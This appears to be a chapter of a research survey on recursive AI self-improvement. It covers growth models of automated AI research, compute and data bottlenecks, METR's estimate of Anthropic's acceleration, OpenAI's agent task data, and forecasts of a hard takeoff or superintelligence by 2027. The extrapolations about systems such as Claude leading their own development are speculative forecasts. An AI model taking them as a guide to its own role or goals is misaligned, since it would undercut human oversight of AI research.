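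In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines would eventually bring about accelerating progress. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

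Good's argument leaves open how hard each further improvement is. Suppose a machine builds a successor that does research twice as fast, but the next improvement of the same size needs three times as much research. The successor will take 1.5 times as long to make it, so progress slows down even though every machine is better than its maker. If the next improvement needs only 1.5 times as much research, the successor takes three-quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Good and adds that an explosion may also not happen if research runs short of another input, such as computing power.

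### A model of the feedback

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a given amount of computing can achieve, and let $E$ be research effort. Then

$$\text{growth rate of } A = k\,E^{a}A^{-b}$$

where $k$ is a constant. The exponent $a$ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is 1 if twice the effort gives twice the speed, and less than 1 if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent $b$ sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

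If a fixed number of people do all the research, growth slows as $A$ rises. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling $A$ lets the same chips do twice as much research. $E$ then rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{a-b}$. Growth accelerates if $a > b$, or equivalently if $r = a/b > 1$.

Each doubling takes $2^{b-a}$ times as long as the previous one. The table shows examples where $a = 1$ and the first doubling takes a year.

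| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14 years |

At $r = 1.2$, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years. That can't happen, so $r$ must eventually fall, and the model applies only until it does.

Even with $r$ below 1, automation could bring a long burst of fast progress. If AI took over the research and multiplied the effort by ten overnight, with $r = 0.7$, progress would start at ten times the old pace and gradually slow down to it. By then, efficiency would have doubled nearly eight times, compared with three times at the old pace over the same period.

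The condition is stricter when AI does only part of the research. If doubling $A$ less than doubles research effort $E$, so that $E$ grows like $A^s$ with $s$ below 1, growth accelerates only when $s \times r$ is greater than 1.

### Published estimates

Researchers can estimate $r$ from historical data. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in effort must offset the growing difficulty, so $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both triple every year, $r$ is 1. If efficiency grows ninefold every year while effort triples, $r$ is 2.

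Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort grows in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They measured effort by the number of human researchers and found that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, so $r$ is probably above 1. They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that needs no additional chips.

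Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which gives an $r$ of 1. But the estimates of efficiency growth they collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for the early stage of training small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If inputs triple, $r$ would be about 0.4 at the low estimate and 2.1 at the high one. The growth in inputs is also uncertain, because AI companies don't publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and running their own models for research.

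Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the present strength of the feedback, using an index that combines many AI benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest a gain of around 9% since coding agents appeared. In the notation above, $s \times r$ is roughly 0.6. They call this calculation rough and think the return has been rising recently.

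A single number for efficiency also does not distinguish between having more researchers and having better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research a chip produces on tasks that AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do.

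If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and $L$ people do the rest, research output can't exceed

$$L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

however much AI labour is available. Here $\sigma$ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half the tasks could raise output to at most 5.9 times what the people produce alone. At 90%, the limit is about 370 times. Efficiency gains without new capabilities eventually hit this limit. New capabilities without efficiency gains only spread the same chips over more tasks.

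Acceleration therefore requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability progress. Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

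These estimates are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback is already strong enough, while Tadepalli asks whether recent trends would eventually make it so. Tadepalli's model also leaves out any shortage of computing for experiments or for training new models, so 49% is too high if those shortages matter.

### Which gains feed back

In this model, a discovery speeds up growth only if it raises research effort by a larger percentage than it raises the difficulty of the next discovery. Suppose program evolution finds a change that raises $A$ by 1%, with $a = 1$ and AI doing all the research. Effort then rises by 1%. At $r = 1.2$, the next improvement becomes 0.83% harder to find, so growth speeds up by about 0.17%. At $r = 0.7$, it becomes 1.43% harder, so growth slows by about 0.43%. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time would raise effort by less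 than 1%, because the finished model does no more work per chip.

Several results from earlier sections could increase research effort directly. A faster attention kernel lets the same chips run more copies of a model, and some of those copies could do research. A better scaffold can let an agent complete tasks it used to fail. Search methods that need fewer samples leave more compute for other experiments. A better improver would help more than any of these if its advantage lasted, but in the Hyperagents experiments the advantage mostly faded.

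Other gains help AI research only indirectly or not at all. Shorter delivery routes and databases that write less data save money, which helps only if a company spends it on AI research. Google's better data-centre scheduling frees computing power, but that power may go to other uses, such as search. A record circle packing does not feed back into AI research.

Some gains also run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels that already run at 50% of the possible efficiency, which can at most become twice as efficient. By contrast, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026. By Amdahl's law, even a part with a lot of room for improvement matters less as it improves, because it takes up a smaller share of the total time.

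Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end when the parts AI can't improve become the main limit on progress. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and less with new model architectures, where checking takes many. Program evolution depends on checks that take few resources, so it is likely to produce spurts unless it can also solve problems whose solutions take more resources to check.

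### The dispute over experiments

The most contested question is whether automated researchers would run out of computing power for their experiments. Even a very capable researcher usually has to test a new training method in a training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

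The research institute Epoch AI argues that if insight and experiments are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, a software-driven acceleration will last only until computing power runs short. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes and examines this argument. Epoch concedes that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other in AI research, but notes that complementarity is common in other parts of the economy.

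The gain from adding researchers depends on how easily labour can substitute for computing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes about two-thirds of research output to computing and one-third to labour. With those weights, ten times as many researchers on the same chips would produce $10^{1/3}$, or about 2.2, times as much research. If the two inputs are harder to substitute, extra labour can raise output only up to a limit. For example, if output is the harmonic mean of labour and computing, and the two start out equal, adding unlimited labour can at most double it.

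The post also objects to measuring effort by the number of researchers, as Eth and Davidson did. Computing grew even faster than that number, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have been made possible by the extra computing. Counting both inputs with the post's growth rates gives an $r$ of about 0.96. If AI multiplies only the labour, about a third of the feedback remains, and $s \times r$ is about 0.3. That would rule out an acceleration unless the weights on labour and computing are badly wrong.

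The data don't yet show whether labour can easily replace computing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labour could easily replace computing in the first model, but the two were strong complements in the second, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed to learn about frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive.

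Eth and Davidson's best reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a training method becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments can grow with the number of researchers. They argue that better algorithms can also shorten the months it takes to train a new generation of models. Algorithms have made both more efficient in the past, and automated researchers could continue this.

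This reply works only if experiments that use little compute remain informative. Developers have mostly used better algorithms to train better models rather than to train the same models with less compute, and an idea that works on last year's model may fail on this year's. The optimizer RS-MR kept its advantage when Li and colleagues moved from small tests to a model with 1.1 billion parameters. That supports Eth and Davidson, but the model was far smaller than the leading ones.

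The sceptics' strongest evidence is that every estimate of software progress comes from years in which computing grew quickly, by about 3.3 times a year according to a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Nobody has observed a leading AI company making progress for years on a fixed stock of chips. Assuming that the gains would continue without new hardware is therefore an extrapolation, whatever the value of $r$.

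The model holds the stock of chips fixed, but in practice it can grow. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop could contribute to acceleration, or even sustain it without the first. It is slower, because companies have to build data centres and find power for them. People would therefore have more time to notice an acceleration that needs new hardware than one that happens entirely in software.

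A shortage of high-quality data could be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite this argument from Ege Erdil, a researcher sceptical of a software-driven explosion, and others. More reasoning can't fully replace data about how a business runs or how patients respond to a drug. Others reply that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he isn't very worried, because models trained on real data can generate more data in simulations. That should work better for physics or programming, where people can check a simulation, than for predicting how an economy will behave.

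Some experiments could narrow the disagreement. The forum post proposes giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the staff alone sped up progress nearly as much as doubling both, the case for a software-driven acceleration would be much stronger.

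### Waiting for test results

Slow tests can also hold back a loop. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science work, says that searching a large space depends on how quickly a system can propose and evaluate candidates. Better models mainly help with the proposals. In Si and colleagues' pretraining experiments, a test took 25 minutes. If a model took one minute to write a change to the training script, making it infinitely fast would shorten each round by less than 4%.

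A stronger model can still reduce the number of rounds the search needs by proposing better changes. But a round that builds on the previous one can't start until the previous one finishes.

Kohli gives drug development as an example of a remaining bottleneck. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, cut work that could take years down to seconds. This helped shorten an early stage of drug discovery from as much as two years to weeks or months, but candidate drugs still have to go through three phases of clinical trials. Computer predictions that aren't fully trustworthy have to be checked against reality, and Kohli names this validation as one of the biggest obstacles to AI-driven science.

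AI research is better placed than medicine for self-accelerating improvement because most of its experiments run on computers. Its slowest test is a full training run. If efficiency doubles, the developer can train an equally good model in half the time, or use the whole gain to train a better model and wait just as long.

### Choosing the problem

Hassabis regards program evolution as promising, but doubts that search alone will be enough. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, he says that a foundation model captures what people already know, and that a search on top of it can reach something new. That search could be evolution or Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used to explore possible moves. Hassabis says that older evolutionary systems never produced properties beyond those their designers had put in, and that foundation models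 might overcome this limit.

When asked whether AlphaEvolve could lead to recursive self-improvement, Hassabis said a fully automatic loop was possible in principle. He was not sure it was desirable, because it could lead to a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in AI's abilities. People still made various decisions in AlphaEvolve. The system was good at improving something specific, like matrix multiplication, but an instruction such as "make a better version of yourself" was not specific enough. Hassabis doubted that a system like it could have invented the transformer, the 2017 neural network design that underlies today's language models.

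A search that refines one design uses up its easy improvements, which is what $b$ measures in the growth model. A new design can provide more of them. If people have to provide the new designs, the loop accelerates only between their contributions. Hassabis put the odds at about even that reaching human-level general AI would need new ideas of this kind rather than scaling up existing methods.

Hassabis said in that interview that AI might eventually solve a Millennium Prize problem, and Alpöge and Claude have since solved one with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier. However, he considered it harder to come up with a good conjecture than to prove one, and Riemann had proposed this one in 1859. By June 2026, Hassabis expected that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity" (McDowell, 2026). That prediction concerns AI as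 a whole and doesn't show whether he has changed his mind about what evolutionary search can do.

### Goals that nobody can score automatically

Kohli is more optimistic about search. In an essay on AI and science, Kohli (2026) writes that many of the hardest scientific problems are search and reasoning problems at their core. In the Sequoia interview, though, he says that AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator its users trust. People could do the scoring in principle, but not for thousands of programs. A mathematician might also want the most elegant of several algorithms that perform equally well, and no existing formula could identify it.

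Much of AI research involves judgements like this. A company has to decide which abilities its next model should have, whether a benchmark still measures them, and whether a surprising result is worth following up. Kohli says one of the main bottlenecks is capturing what matters about a problem. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve spent much of their time on this, rewriting scoring functions that rewarded the wrong thing.

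A loop can accelerate without solving this problem, but only narrowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broader ones that most of the economy needs, and only the first kind has to feed back into the loop. AI could therefore keep getting better at optimizing code, and probably at much of mathematics, while progressing slowly in less measurable work. They think gains might eventually spread from the measurable tasks to the others.

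*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, September 2026) surveys experimental work ranging from models that train on their own output to agents that rewrite their own code. It finds good evidence that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but concludes that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". The main constraints it identifies are the quality of feedback, interactions between changes, and the need for independent testing, none of which more computing alone would remove.

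## How fast AI research is speeding up, and what these loops contribute

AI research was already speeding up in 2026, mostly because researchers were using coding agents as assistants. Program evolution should therefore be judged by how much it adds to that speedup.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

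The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

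The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, according to a summary by the blog Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

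OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the same index. That is 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, though the two periods overlap and the versions of the index may differ.

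A faster trend also doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and none on the fourth. The acceleration came around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These models improved about two to three times as fast as the others. But developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so Epoch AI could not isolate one cause.

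### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR thinks AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it calls that number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

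Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. A company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to give them more computing for experiments, and some of the faster progress would then come from that computing. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

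If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46, which is 46% of the gain from doubling both. Growth in research compute is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can expand its experiments without making its final training runs grow faster. The share of the gain attributed to AI then depends on whether one counts the extra experiments AI made worthwhile.

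If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better software and from growth in training compute. Suppose each normally provides half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to become nine times as fast (three squared). Cotra gives a range of four to nine, and raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner.

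In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model gave a similar number, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity is different from a company's pace. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This inference assumes that the new code is as concise and as good as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

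### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

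In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

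In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models. The statement therefore rests partly on a forecast and doesn't confirm that current models have doubled the pace of research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

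### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the work that researchers give them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of task:

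| Type of task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so these figures don't come from a fixed test. OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise. The success rate would rise even with the same model if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents tend to fail. If they instead delegated harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

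OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), describes how it made such estimates, using an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also announced in the report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition allows for supervision, it is compatible with a 35% success rate on unaided tasks of less than a day.

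People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division of labor, in which Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals.

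OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep frontier coding agents. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team would be equally productive either way, the second answer implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, since 1/0.6 is 1.67. With the exponents in Tadepalli's model, the first answer implies a factor of only about 1.3. Both are far below the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. Some of OpenAI's staff may have undervalued frontier agents because they imagined falling back on older ones, and three months is too short to reorganise a team. Still, the gap between the two companies' results is a good reason not to rely on either's surveys.

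### Where program evolution fits in

None of the published figures from Anthropic or OpenAI isolates what program evolution contributes. All the figures above measure AI help of every kind, including answering questions, fixing bugs, watching training runs and writing code. OpenAI sorts its agents' work by phase of research, such as building, running and analysing, so an agent that writes one kernel and an agent that evolves a thousand versions of it would both count as building code. METR's published list of the data it saw includes benchmark scores, headcount, surveys and amounts of code, but nothing specific to evolutionary search. The redacted evidence may contain more.

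People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, not through fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Program-evolution runs are mostly unattended, so this indirectly suggests that they were not the main cause of the acceleration at Anthropic.

If efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, Google's 1% saving in Gemini's training time is worth about three days of ordinary progress. Doubling the rate of progress would take about 109 additional savings of that size every year. This calculation covers only one known result and doesn't estimate the method's total contribution, because Google may have found other savings that it hasn't published.

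The low success rates in OpenAI's table suggest where the method could help. If an agent succeeds at a coding task 25% of the time, five independent attempts would include at least one success 76% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because agents probably fail some tasks almost every time. The method also needs an automatic test to recognise a success, and building evaluation environments is one of the tasks that agents do worst. Repeated attempts with a test don't require an archive or parent selection, so even a large gain from them would be little evidence for the value of evolution.

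### A comparison that would isolate it

Several teams have removed the archive or the selection of parents on small public problems, as described earlier. A laboratory could do the same on its own research tasks, such as speeding up a kernel or improving a training recipe. Every version of the search would use the same frozen model, tools, starting program, instructions and evaluator. Each would also have the same budget for model calls and for tests. Four versions would separate the main parts:

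- an archive, with better programs more likely to become parents
- an archive, with parents drawn at random
- no archive, with every attempt starting from the best program so far
- no archive, with every attempt starting from the original program

The first and last conditions differ in everything that evolution adds. Comparing the first with the second measures the value of selection, and comparing the first with the third shows whether keeping weaker programs is worthwhile. The budget should limit tokens and testing time, not the number of programs. Researchers would pick each run's winner on one set of tests and report its score on another.

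The experiment also needs enough runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, when repeated runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each version needs about

$$n = 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs. Ferreira and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.0027 bits per byte when an agent edited a small training script for 24 hours of training time. Detecting a difference of the same size would take 16 runs of each version, or 1,536 GPU-hours for all four. Si and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, by comparison, would have used up to 29,000. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many runs. The standard deviation comes from only three runs, so these are rough numbers, but a leading laboratory could easily afford the experiment.

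The laboratory would also have to test the winners on larger models. To measure the effect on research as a whole, it could randomly assign suitable projects to two groups with the same agents and computing power, and give only one group an evolutionary search tool. It would then compare how long the projects in each group take to reach a target set in advance, including the hours people spend building evaluators.

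Testing for acceleration also requires comparing two groups of runs. In one group, each round's useful discoveries, such as a faster kernel or a better scaffold, would be added to the system that runs the next round, while the other group would keep the same system throughout. If the first group's lead kept growing over many rounds, that would be evidence that improvements help produce further improvements. A lead that appeared once and then stayed constant would suggest a one-off gain.

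### What the forecasts predict

In what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation from METR's result, AI reaches superintelligence within a year if it keeps speeding up its own development at the implied rate. This assumes that no new bottleneck appears. METR found no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is close to fully automated by the end of that year.

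In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is strong evidence about problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about choosing research goals, where both OpenAI and Anthropic still find people ahead.

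Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil's argument about a shortage of data, mentioned earlier, would help to explain why that date is well after Patel's.

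The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a panel's forecasts of when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events.

Patel expects AI to match the best experts about 20 years before the panel expects it to beat professionals at the 90th percentile. Matching the best experts is harder, so different definitions can't explain why the panel's dates are so much later. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since the panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
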